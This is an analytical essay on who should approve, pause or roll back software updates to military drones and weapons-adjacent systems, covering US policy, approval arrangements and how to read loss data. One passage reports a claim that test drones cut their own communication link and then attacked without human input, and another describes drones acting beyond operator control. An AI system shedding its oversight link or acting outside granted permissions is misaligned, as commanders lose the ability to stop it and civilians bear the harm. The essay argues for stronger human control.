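# Human Oversight of Field Updates to Military Autonomy: Operator Roles, Alert Thresholds and Accountability

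## What is being updated, and which systems are "weapons-adjacent"?

Onboard autonomy is software on a military platform, such as a drone, a boat or a ground vehicle, that chooses actions without a human command for each one. It may hold a course after the radio link fails, search an area, or pick out vehicles in a camera image. Armed forces keep changing this software after a system enters service because opponents adapt, conditions differ from those the engineers planned for, and faults emerge. Such a change is a field update, whether technicians load it at a base, near the front or, in a few trials, onto an aircraft in flight.

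The people who oversee these changes must watch how a fleet performs, judge whether the software is the cause when it performs badly, approve or refuse new versions, and answer for the consequences. Armed forces have published rules for weapons that select their own targets, and a fair amount about making updates faster, but little public writing focuses on who should approve or stop an update, and on what evidence.

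### Flying the aircraft and running the mission

Newer US uncrewed aircraft have two layers of software. Flight autonomy, or flight control, handles the basic tasks, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes as taking off, sticking to a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy sits above it and determines what the aircraft should do, including where to go next, how to route around a no-fly zone and how to respond to unexpected events. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit developing tactics for these aircraft, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in the magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

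The aircraft belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. A government-owned standard defines how the two layers connect, so that one company's mission software can run on another company's airframe. The Navy has a similar arrangement on the BQM-177A, an unarmed target drone that imitates an anti-ship missile. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) describes the drone's foundation layer, which turns high-level mission commands into real-time flight-control inputs.

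Most of the updates that raise hard oversight questions are in the mission layer, and evidence that the aircraft flies safely is little help in judging them. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that, with a fixed connection between the layers, software companies can update the mission layer "without worrying about the safety of the aircraft itself", but this is true only in the narrow sense that a sound flight layer keeps the aircraft from stalling. The aircraft can still fly, under full control, to a place where it will not survive, or report a tractor as a missile launcher.

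### Four kinds of field update

It helps to sort updates by what they alter, since a very small file can make a large difference to what a platform does.

The mildest kind of update changes settings and mission data, which the software reads, but not the software itself. Examples are a search altitude, a list of known radar signals, or the confidence a drone must reach before it reports an object. Combat aircraft hold much of this in a mission data file, which helps the crew identify and locate threats and which some people call "the brains of the airplane", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force spectrum wing activates new unit*. After an F-35 fighter lands, its sensor data go to reprogramming centres in the United States. Engineers there work out what has changed and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* reports, ask whether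 the change is significant enough to justify a new file. Even mild updates can still cause harm. If a technician lowers a reporting threshold from 90% confidence to 60%, the recognition software stays the same, but the people who receive its reports get a longer and less reliable list.

A retrained recognition model is a bigger change. The model labels what a camera or sonar picks up, and is trained on examples. It becomes less accurate through drift, a growing mismatch between the conditions in its training data and those in which it is used. The US Navy's mine-hunting underwater drones, which are unarmed, use such models to tell explosives from fish traps, and sailors review the images. The Navy used to need six months to deploy a new model. It now sends models to the drones remotely when they surface, and deployment takes less than a week, an official told gCaptain. Any checking has to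 fit within that week. A retrained model needs more checking than a new setting does, because only testing can show how its performance has changed. It may recognise a new type of mine but do worse on an old one.

New decision software replaces the part of the system that plans and chooses. In February 2026 an Anduril YFQ-44A, one of the CCA prototypes, flew under Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice. Anduril reported that Lattice completed the same test points as Hivemind. This gives an overseer some assurance about those test points, but much less about how the two packages would differ in situations outside the test plan. Such swaps are becoming part of the business model. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes mission autonomy as "software sold separately", with a pool of six companies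 from which the Air Force can license software at any point over six years.

The last kind of update widens the permission state, meaning the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. The code that flies, searches and recognises may not change. Anduril's Altius drones can run an entire mission cycle by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator (the person who directs or supervises the platform during a mission) must still make the final call to engage or abort. That restriction comes partly from the drone's design and partly from standing procedure. If a unit lifted it, the drone would be a different weapon, even though its abilities would be the same. Unarmed platforms have permission states too. If a reconnaissance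 drone that used to send its findings to an analyst may now send them straight to a gun battery, it has had a serious upgrade even if its recognition software is unchanged.

A supplier may ship several of these changes in one package and call it a "minor update", which describes the supplier's view of the work involved. The person approving the package needs a list of what it alters.

### How US policy sorts autonomous weapons

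The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise. The directive categorizes systems by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

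Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset designed to let an operator terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. If the drones hunt for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still striking a group that a human selected. Observers also disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Just Security says Israel's Harpy drone, which could attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous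 under the Pentagon's wording, and cites reports that Russia's V2U can do the whole job without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, says nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a platform, though Russia is the closest.

Public debate mostly uses "loop" terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches to the official categories. "Human in the loop" means semi-autonomous, because the weapon engages only targets a person has chosen. "Human on the loop" means operator-supervised, because a person watches the weapon and can halt it. "Human out of the loop" means full autonomy. The directive uses none of these phrases. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires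 human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The US government has said that no single level of judgment suits every case.

Critics find the phrase vague, with some reason, but it has one advantage for field updates. A standard about human judgment can cover people who act before an engagement. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position during an engagement, so they leave out the engineer who retrained the recognition model and the officer who approved it, even though their judgment affects every engagement that follows.

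The Department of Defense also has terms close in meaning to "permission state". An "operating state" is a variable that reflects the system's status, and a "state transition matrix" sets out how the system can move from one state to another. These terms are broader, since a system's status includes more than what it may do without being asked, but engineers can use them to record a change of permissions.

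### Weapons-adjacent systems

All of these categories concern weapons, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. A weapons-adjacent system is a platform that does not apply force itself but influences how force is used. The term is a working label with no official status in the directive, and three cases test the definition.

The clearest example of a weapons-adjacent system is an unarmed drone that passes target locations to artillery. It carries no explosives, but if it reports the wrong building, shells may hit that building. Fighting this way is now ordinary. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in data from reconnaissance drones, satellites and acoustic sensors and connects to the Polish TOPAZ artillery system, according to a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Bondar and Mande would go further than a separate label and have the legal definition of an autonomous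 weapon system cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, including software that directs other platforms' fire. They are right that the decisive choice may happen far from the munition. But they would also include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could cover almost everything in an army. Keeping a separate term for systems that inform an attack without choosing it preserves a distinction that matters in establishing who decided what.

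Decoys are harder to classify. The Air Force plans to use some of its CCA jets to lure enemy fire away from piloted fighters, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*. Such a decoy doesn't find targets, but it affects the enemy's use of force. A fault in its software could expose the crews it was meant to protect or draw fire towards people uninvolved in the fight. That seems enough to count it as weapons-adjacent, though this is an inference. Because a decoy that never returns may have done its job, an overseer would have to read its record differently from those of other systems.

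An unarmed vehicle that can carry weapons becomes weapons-adjacent as soon as its owner plans to arm it, and the approvals it received while unarmed should be reviewed when it is armed. The YFQ-44A has already flown with an inert missile in early weapons-integration tests, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress Autonomy Tests*. Software moves between platforms even more easily than missiles do. Shield AI holds a Navy contract to put Hivemind, which has also flown the YFQ-44A, on the unarmed BQM-177A target drone. A search routine approved for a target drone, where the worst outcome was a spoiled exercise, could therefore end up on an aircraft with live weapons.

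A workable test for whether a platform is weapons-adjacent is whether a plausible error in its software could change whom or what a weapon hits. A driverless supply truck matters to a battle, and its failure may lead to deaths, but it falls outside the category because a fault in its software does not normally change what anyone shoots at.

### The update cycle, with an example fleet

One fictional example, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, will serve throughout. A unit operates a fleet of unarmed reconnaissance drones that flies 40 sorties a week and reports target locations to an artillery unit, where an officer approves each fire mission. The fleet's normal attrition rate, the share of sorties in which a drone is lost, is 5%, or two drones in an average week.

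Suppose that one week the fleet loses six drones, which is 15% of its sorties. A complete update cycle would then run as follows.

1. Monitor. Staff record losses, failed missions and target reports that later proved wrong, along with the software version on each drone.
2. Alert. A monitored measure reaches its alert threshold, the level at which the system must notify a person. If nothing about the drones or their surroundings has in fact changed, and the unit simply had a bad week, this is a false alarm.
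3. Diagnose. Engineers and operators look for the cause. It could be drift in the recognition model, but also weather, new enemy jamming, a faulty batch of batteries or a riskier set of missions.
4. Decide. The update authority, the person or office entitled to approve a change, chooses whether to change the software, restrict the flying or leave things alone.
5. Test. Engineers try the candidate version on the new conditions, and also on the old ones that the current version handles well.
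6. Install. Technicians load the approved version, perhaps on a few drones before the rest.
7. Watch. Staff compare the new version's results with those of the old one.
8. Roll back. If the results are worse, the unit returns the drones to an earlier approved version.

Real military procedures contain much of this. Air Combat Command describes its reprogramming process for electronic warfare as detecting the signals that threats emit, analysing their effect, reprogramming the mission data files and fielding the changes. For machine-learning models, *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists monitoring after deployment, getting data back, rapid retraining, validation and redeployment. Both outlines end when the new version goes out, and neither includes rollback. They are short descriptions of tools and processes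 built for speed, so the units involved may still be able to roll back an update, but the published emphasis is on getting updates out.

### Approving an attack and approving the software

In the example, the human in the loop at the guns is the artillery officer, who weighs a reported location against whatever else is known and approves or refuses one fire mission. The person acting as update authority, by contrast, approves a version of the software without knowing which locations it will report, and the approval stays in force until somebody withdraws it. A version that remains in service for ten weeks shapes the reports from 400 sorties.

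Suppose each sortie produces one target report, and the old version put 1% of them in the wrong place. The new version finds more targets in woodland but misplaces 3%. Over ten weeks, it reports 12 wrong locations where the old version would have reported four. The artillery officer, who sees the reports one at a time, has almost no chance of noticing less than one extra error a week. Before any shells were fired, the update authority could have found the difference by testing both versions on the same images.

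## Who should decide what when autonomy is updated?

Whoever has authority over updates, whether a technician at the launch site or an office on another continent, will lack some of the evidence, because the people who first notice a problem can rarely find its cause. In the week when the example fleet loses six drones instead of the usual two, at least six kinds of people are involved in the response.

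### What each person can see

The operator sees trouble earliest, but only on one flight at a time. If eight operators share the week's 40 sorties equally, each flies five, and a typical operator loses one drone or none. That operator may know that fog was thick or that the drone wandered before the picture froze, and has seconds or minutes to act. This is enough information to justify bringing a drone home or switching off a function, but not to tell whether faulty software or bad luck caused the problem. Jamming further limits what the operator can see. Lt. Col. Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, imagines a reconnaissance drone that loses its link, works through a preset list of search areas and flies back towards its operator until it can transmit what it found. The operator can't supervise the drone for much of that flight.

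The unit commander can consider all six losses together and has hours to do so. The commander also knows whether the week's missions were riskier than usual and what the artillery would lose if the drones stopped flying. That makes the commander well placed to decide whether to ground the fleet or return it to an earlier approved version. But few commanders will know how a recognition model works, and all are under pressure to keep flying, so they are unlikely to judge a new model well from the supplier's covering note.

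The maintainer or software custodian, who records which software version each drone carries, may be the only person to notice that five of six lost drones ran the same version or had batteries from the same batch. Custodians can check this within a day. They should be able to refuse an update package whose contents don't match its approval, but they have no special knowledge of whether a mission is worth the risk.

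Developers know the code and the training data, but a contractor usually has a poor view of the fighting and a commercial interest in whether an update is approved. It therefore makes sense for developers to propose and explain changes and for somebody else to approve them. Their explanations matter most when nobody could spot the change from outside. Burak Oktenli points out in *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2026) that engineers and commanders set a drone swarm's decision rule long before it flies. Some swarms attack only when every drone's readings pass its own threshold, while in others one lead drone coordinates and the rest follow. An update could switch a swarm from the first rule to the second without changing any drone's camera or weapon, and anyone who deceived the lead drone would then misdirect the whole swarm.

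An independent tester can run the old and new versions on the same images. The comparison might take hours if a library of images is ready, but could take weeks if the tester has to collect them first. The tester can decide whether a version meets a stated standard in stated conditions, but a commander should decide whether the mission justifies the remaining risk.

Legal advisers know the rules and the intended use, but depend on others to tell them what the software does. They may also have very little time. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Col. Andrew McKee and Lt. Col. Christina Colclough discuss an enemy that disguises its tanks with tyres. Friendly sensors stop recognising the tanks, and the unit wants new software within hours. The adviser first has to decide whether the change needs a new legal review. Oktenli would also have the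 reviewer establish, before the system flies, at what point a human exercises judgment in each mode of operation.

The US Air Force already divides similar work among several groups. *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a Department of the Air Force manual, covers updates to the systems that identify radar and other signals. Aircrew or maintainers report a deficiency, an officer in their wing typically turns it into a formal request, the major command above them validates the request, and a specialist reprogramming centre develops the remedy. The centre and the command have five possible responses: take no action, change tactics, reprogram, alter the hardware or buy new hardware. The manual is good evidence that a large air force can assign reporting, validating and building to different people. It's weaker evidence about learned models, because an engineer can inspect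 a list of known radar signals entry by entry, while retraining may change how a model treats images that nobody thought to test.

### A division of decisions

One reasonable allocation follows, argued from what each person can see and not taken from any regulation.

| Change | Who decides | What they need first | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a drone, a function or the fleet | Operator for one drone; unit commander for the fleet | A reasonable doubt | Nobody beforehand; the commander reviews an operator's pause afterwards |
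| Roll back to an earlier approved version | Unit commander | Custodian's word that the old version still works with the current hardware and mission data | Custodian |
| Adjust settings | Unit commander inside a tested range; update authority outside it | Test results across the range | Tester, by narrowing the range |
| Install a new model | Update authority outside the unit | Developer's list of changes; tester's comparison with the old version; legal adviser's view on whether it needs review | Tester or legal adviser; the commander may decline to fly it |
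| Widen permissions | A more senior update authority, for a named place and period | All of the above, plus tests of the newly permitted action | Tester, legal adviser or commander; the operator can narrow permissions again in flight |

Decisions lower in the table require stronger evidence because mistakes are harder to notice and undo. Even a pause carries risk. A grounded reconnaissance fleet leaves the artillery working from older information, and a decoy that turns for home may expose the crew it was protecting. Rollback is also risky because the earlier version passed its tests in earlier conditions, and the unit presumably had a reason to replace it.

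### How much of the update decision to automate

Software could take over parts of this work. Engineers' standard scale for describing how much is the one Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

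Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added in 2000 that a system can have different levels of automation for different jobs. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) lists the four jobs they identified: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The right level for each depends on how well people perform, how reliable the automation is and how serious mistakes would be.

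Arguments about autonomous weapons usually concern the level of the attack decision, but the update decision has its own level, and the two can differ widely. An unarmed drone that retrains its recognition model overnight, installs the result and notifies its operator in the morning would be at level 7 for updates, even though it attacks nothing.

For updates, the four jobs are collecting flight records, working out whether the software is at fault, choosing a remedy and installing it. Collecting records can be almost fully automatic, since people do it slowly and a missing entry seldom hurts anyone by itself. Diagnosis software can usefully rank the possible causes, but a person should see the ranking and the evidence behind it. The choice of a new model should be automated no higher than level 5, because one mistaken approval can affect hundreds of sorties. *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study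 of automated machine learning in companies, draws a similar rule from the 2000 framework, that human intervention is essential where the effect is both significant and potentially harmful. Pausing a function can be more automatic. A drone whose camera readings stop making sense could switch off target reporting immediately and alert the operator, at level 7, with little danger in most missions.

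Level 5 also offers weaker protection than it appears to, because an officer who trusts a faulty diagnosis will approve a faulty update. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automation that recommends or carries out decisions depends more on well-judged human trust than automation that only gathers and analyses information. A partial remedy is to drop to level 3 and show a few options. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that 20 of 36 systems for exploring data already worked this way. For a drone unit, the options might be to carry on, restrict the flying, roll back or install the candidate. The officer would have to compare these at least briefly, which a yes-or-no prompt to install does not require.

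*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes this kind of scale because a single line from human control to full automation makes every gain in one look like a loss of the other. It recommends aiming for high levels of both. With updates, for example, automatic version records and a one-button rollback are forms of automation that give the commander more control.

### Four ways to arrange approval

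The first option is for the operator to approve each update. This puts the decision with someone who knows the local conditions but has seen perhaps five of the week's 40 flights and may have a drone in the air when the request arrives. If some of the eight operators accept and others refuse, the fleet splits between versions, and the artillery officer receives reports that look identical but differ in reliability. Operator approval is a poor sole check on a new model, though an operator's refusal to fly a version is still a valuable warning.

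Under a veto, which is level 6, an update installs unless the operator objects. That is a bad rule on a battlefield, where an operator's silence may only mean that the link is jammed. If the operator has two minutes to object and the link is down for ten, the update installs before the operator can respond. Designers could make the drone wait for an acknowledgement, but that would turn the veto into an approval. Vetoes work much better when the software is narrowing its own permissions, because a lost link then leaves the drone in the more cautious state.

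Under the third arrangement, a commander approves changes within limits set by someone more senior. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the force of doctrine, describes a precedent in which an area air defence commander specifies the conditions and limits within which others may use delegated authority, including control over when weapons may fire. For the example fleet, a higher headquarters might let the unit commander set the reporting threshold anywhere between 80% and 95% and choose between two tested models, for 14 days. The commander could then respond the same afternoon. But if each setting has only been tested separately, a hard-pressed commander may set several to their most permissive values at once and fly a combination that nobody has tested. The expiry date also matters, because a sensible range can become obsolete when the enemy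 adapts.

The last option sends everything to a remote authority, which can compare many units and is under less pressure from any one of them, but is slow. The Department of the Air Force's manual calls for urgent changes to reach the field within 72 hours. At 40 sorties a week, the example fleet flies about 17 times in three days. With attrition at 15%, it would lose two or three drones in that time, compared with about one at the normal rate. McKee and Colclough call the US Army's centralised legal reviews "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up with tactical change. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the Air Force is trying to shorten its own process under the name Agile Integrated Reprogramming.

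Much of the harm from delay is avoided if the commander can pause or roll back while the remote authority works. So the arrangements combine fairly naturally, with local control over reversible changes inside tested limits and outside approval for new models and wider permissions. This combination offers no quick remedy when every approved version performs badly, and the unit must then fly less, fly with known faults or wait.

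### Earlier control, or control at the point of attack?

The update authority's decision matters more when nobody can catch an error later. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that this is the case for many armed drones. Human approval of each attack requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and Carey thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming routinely cuts the link, so the human's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can properly review, and Carey writes that approving machine-generated targets within seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He allows that fibre-optic drones resist jamming and that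 deliberate approval still works in calmer places.

In his alternative, commanders first select a program, which sets the target classes a system may engage, its rules of engagement and its degree of autonomy. They then divide the battlefield into cells, each with a risk rating, a ceiling on autonomy and an expiry time. A system with a high enough certified rating might attack a defined class of target by itself in an empty cell, while a cell containing a hospital would have a much lower ceiling. The drone carries this map from launch, so it can apply the limits without a radio link. When a cell's time expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode.

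Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, also argues that the Pentagon focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and urges it to define human judgment across the whole engagement process. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that the United States already counts the people who design or approve systems among those who remain accountable.

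Under Carey's scheme, a certified rating belongs to a software version. If a unit installs a new model and keeps the old rating, every cell on the map relies on a certificate issued for different software. Carey doesn't say so, but the unit would need to suspend the rating until the new version has passed its own tests. His scheme is also awkward for updates in flight, because changing a program mid-mission requires the link whose absence justified the autonomy.

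Carey's criticism of hurried approvals could also apply to his own proposal. He favours earlier decisions because people can make them at human speed, but if new models arrive every few hours, the update authority becomes another tired officer rushing to approve a machine's work. Deciding earlier helps only if someone protects the time to decide. Staff shortages make that harder. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* puts Ukrainian frontline units at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength and describes this as a reason for the turn to autonomy. Armies that are short of operators may well be short of testers too.

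Human control can also be lost without jamming. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones in a test cut their own communications link, then searched for targets and attacked without human input. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. If the account is right, someone chose to give up the link, and that choice should have its own approval.

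Ray Ramos (2026) makes the opposing case from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemies were approaching. He authorised fire on what proved to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he would not let it make the lethal decision. He argues that in close ground combat a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that software matches patterns without understanding which is true. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

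His evidence is one engagement and an argument about what computers can't do. He doesn't compare human and machine error rates, and his story is about a human error. The story does show how much a person deciding whether to use force depends on what others report. Ramos's sources agreed with each other and were wrong. Two reconnaissance drones with the same flawed recognition model would also agree, and an artillery officer could take the second report as confirmation of the first. Anyone who wants a human to make the final decision therefore has a strong reason to want careful approval of updates to the unarmed systems that inform that decision.

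Carey's and Ramos's views have similar implications for new recognition models but differ on permissions. Under Carey's scheme, good enough test results could justify letting a weapon select targets alone in a suitable cell. On Ramos's view, no improvement in test scores could justify this in close ground combat, so an update authority shouldn't have the power to allow it there. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. Such a law would prevent any military approver from authorizing some updates.

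A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can go wrong when people exercise control only in advance. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes drones that were wholly beyond their operators' control. They had been trained to target fuel canisters and identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians running for shelter. Carey could fairly reply that his map would never have allowed drones to operate this freely on a city street. But that safeguard depends on the commander drawing the map honestly, and no operator could call the drone off when people ran into its path.

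The example fleet can combine the two positions. Its drones may lose their links, but the artillery officer sits elsewhere, usually with a working link and some time. In many weapons-adjacent systems, the person deciding whether to fire still has the conditions that Carey says have vanished for attack drones. An army can approve the recognition model carefully and also have a person decide on each fire mission, provided that reports don't arrive faster than that person can weigh them. *Machines Under Command*, a commentary in The American Mind, suggests a similar division for weapons themselves, using an existing air-defence category. In a dense city, autonomous systems would operate under "weapons hold", which the article says requires a human to authorise each engagement.

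### Who may raise a drone's autonomy, and who may lower it?

Operators can change a drone's permissions during a flight as well as before it. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, worked with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, on DroneResponse, a system for supervising several drones in emergencies. Each role a drone can take, such as searching or tracking, comes with permissions that people can change mid-mission. A drone allowed to start tracking a possible drowning victim by itself has more autonomy than one that must first ask a person to confirm the sighting. The operator might grant that permission after seeing the drone classify objects accurately, and withdraw it in weather the vision model wasn't trained for. Operators could also change the confidence threshold at which tracking begins. In military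 use, changes to either the permissions or the threshold would be field updates.

The paper separates these temporary changes from longer-term ones, such as retraining the vision model for future missions. It also cites earlier research showing that frequent changes of autonomy made operators less aware of the situation and forced them to keep reassessing what the drones were doing. Agrawal and colleagues based their design on brainstorming sessions, interviews and early field tests, but had not yet evaluated it with first responders flying physical drones. The work therefore demonstrates a way to give operators these powers, but does not show that operators use them well.

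A practical argument for letting the same person both reduce and increase autonomy is that an operator who needs headquarters to lift a restriction on a drone may hesitate to impose it. An operator who restricts a drone because of fog should not have to wait a day for permission to resume normal work when the fog clears after ten minutes.

Raising autonomy takes far more evidence than lowering it, because raising it after a lucky run can put shells in the wrong place, while lowering it on a hunch usually loses some time or misses a target. A single operator can't gather enough evidence to raise it. Suppose an operator sees 20 correct reports in a row and decides that the drone can be trusted with more autonomy. If errors occur independently, the example's new version, which misplaces 3% of targets, has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of producing such a run. The old version, with its 1% error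 rate, has about an 82% chance. A perfect run is therefore likely from either version and is weak evidence of which one is flying.

A sensible compromise is to let operators restore permissions up to the ceiling in force at take-off. In the example fleet, an operator who distrusts the drone's reports could require a human to check each image before the report goes to the artillery. If fog was the reason, the same operator could lift the check when the fog clears. If the drone behaved oddly and nobody knows why, the unit commander should agree before the operator lifts the check. No operator could let reports trigger fire without the artillery officer's approval, because that would exceed the ceiling.

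Even "lower" needs defining in advance, because removing a permission doesn't always make a drone safer. DroneResponse normally sends a drone home when its battery runs low, but a human can forbid this during a critical task. Discussions with the US Navy led to a different rule for man-overboard searches. If a drone has found someone and no other help is near, the system automatically disables the return, so that the drone lands on the water and serves as a beacon. Forbidding the return restricts what the drone can do and may lead to its loss, but it could save the person in the water. The update authority should define the safe state for each mission and let the operator put the drone in that state without asking.

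## What do losses and failed missions reveal about the software?

A rise in losses is a good reason to investigate, but not by itself a good reason to change the software. In the example fleet's bad week, six drones fail to return instead of the usual two. The increase has at least six possible causes, and a field update would fix only some of them.

### Six explanations for the same losses

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Could an update cure it? |
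|---|---|---|
| Enemy adaptation | Losses begin around one date or place, whatever software the drones carry; neighbouring units suffer too | Sometimes |
| Jamming | Signals fade before contact ends; surviving drones on the same routes record interference | Partly, if the software handles a lost signal badly |
| Weather | Losses fall on the worst days; sorties in ordinary weather go as usual | Rarely; the unit can wait |
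| Faulty hardware batch | Lost drones share a production batch; unused drones from it fail bench tests | Occasionally |
| Riskier tasking | Each kind of mission is as dangerous as before, but the unit flies more of the dangerous kinds | No |
| Software fault | Losses follow one version across missions, weather and batches; engineers can reproduce the error | Yes, or a rollback could |

This evidence is easy to misread. If five of the six lost drones ran the same software version, the significance depends on how many of the 40 sorties that version flew. If it flew 34, chance alone would put about five of the six losses on it. If it flew only 20, the pattern is more suspicious, but even if both versions were equally reliable, at least five of the losses would fall on that one about 9% of the time. A custodian who also compares batteries, cameras and launch crews will probably find something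 the lost drones have in common, even if it had nothing to do with the losses.

A shift to riskier missions can raise losses without any change to the drones, and the rise can look like a software problem. Suppose a fleet flies 30 routine sorties a week, with a 2% loss rate, and ten dangerous ones, with a 14% loss rate. It will lose two drones in an average week. If the commander switches to ten routine sorties and 30 dangerous ones, the average rises to between four and five, with the same drones and the same software. The choice of target matters at least as much in real campaigns. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, as finding that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-protected target, around ten reach it.

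Total losses can also stay almost flat while their causes change. The Odessa Journal's *Russian strike drones are increasingly getting lost during attacks* gives Ukrainian counts for two nights in 2024. On 2 October, Russia launched 105 Shahed-type attack drones, of which Ukraine shot down 78 and attributed 23 losses to electronic interference. On the night of 1 December, Russia launched 110, including decoys, of which Ukraine shot down 52 and attributed 50 losses to interference. The loss rate fell from 96% to 93%, so anyone monitoring only the total would have seen a slight improvement, but the share lost to interference roughly doubled, from 22% to 45%. These figures come from the defender and cover only two nights. Russia had also been increasing its production of airframes, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, so changes in the drones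 themselves may explain part of the shift.

The timing of a fall in performance helps to identify enemy adaptation. According to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, the hit rate of one type of guided rocket fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–24, and often to about 8% in 2025, as Russian air defences adjusted. A bad update would more likely cause a sudden fall on the day technicians installed it.

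Hardware faults that keep a drone on the ground may not appear in the attrition rate, which is a share of sorties. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran of a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks that about a quarter of its small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, had a fault that stopped them taking off, usually in the radio receiver or video transmitter. A software update in the field sometimes fixed the fault but often didn't. In Jajcay's account, as Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* notes, a big tree could also break the radio link, which might look a lot like jamming to the operator.

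Several causes of failure often occur together. Winter, for example, brings snow, which is rare in the recognition model's training data, and cold, which weakens the batteries. The cleanest way to isolate the software's effect is to fly two approved versions in the same period and assign missions to drones at random, so that weather, enemy action and hardware affect both versions about equally. This is slow at 40 sorties a week. Replaying recorded flights through both versions is faster, but it can only reproduce conditions that a drone survived long enough to record.

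The cause of a loss or failed mission also doesn't determine the best remedy. An update might reduce losses to jamming by improving what the drone does when its link fails, even though the software didn't cause the jamming. And if a software fault appears only in fog, the best immediate response may be to ground the drone in those conditions.

Public data don't show how often software is to blame. RUSI's widely repeated 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month came from three unnamed officers, and UAS Vision points out that it did not specify which models it included. Jajcay's account separates faults by cause but covers only one unit's experience. The Shahed counts separate drones lost to interference from those shot down, but none of these figures identifies a software version.

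### What attrition leaves out

A lost drone usually takes its flight records with it. In the bad week, the unit recovers 34 sets of logs, all from flights that ended safely. If one of them records a navigation fault, the fault appears to affect about 3% of flights. Across all 40 flights, the true figure could be from 2.5%, if none of the six lost drones had the fault, to 17.5%, if all of them did. Sending data back during the flight narrows this range, but a drone can't do this without a radio link, which is when it depends most on onboard autonomy. A model retrained on the recovered images also learns mainly from conditions in which drones survived.

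Video evidence can overrepresent successful flights, because a collection of strike videos contains few of the flights that failed before reaching a target. *Beyond the drone line* (European Security & Defence, 2025) suggests that first-person-view drones received arguably outsized attention largely because they are well suited to filming their own strikes, although it adds that their reputation has become more deserved over time.

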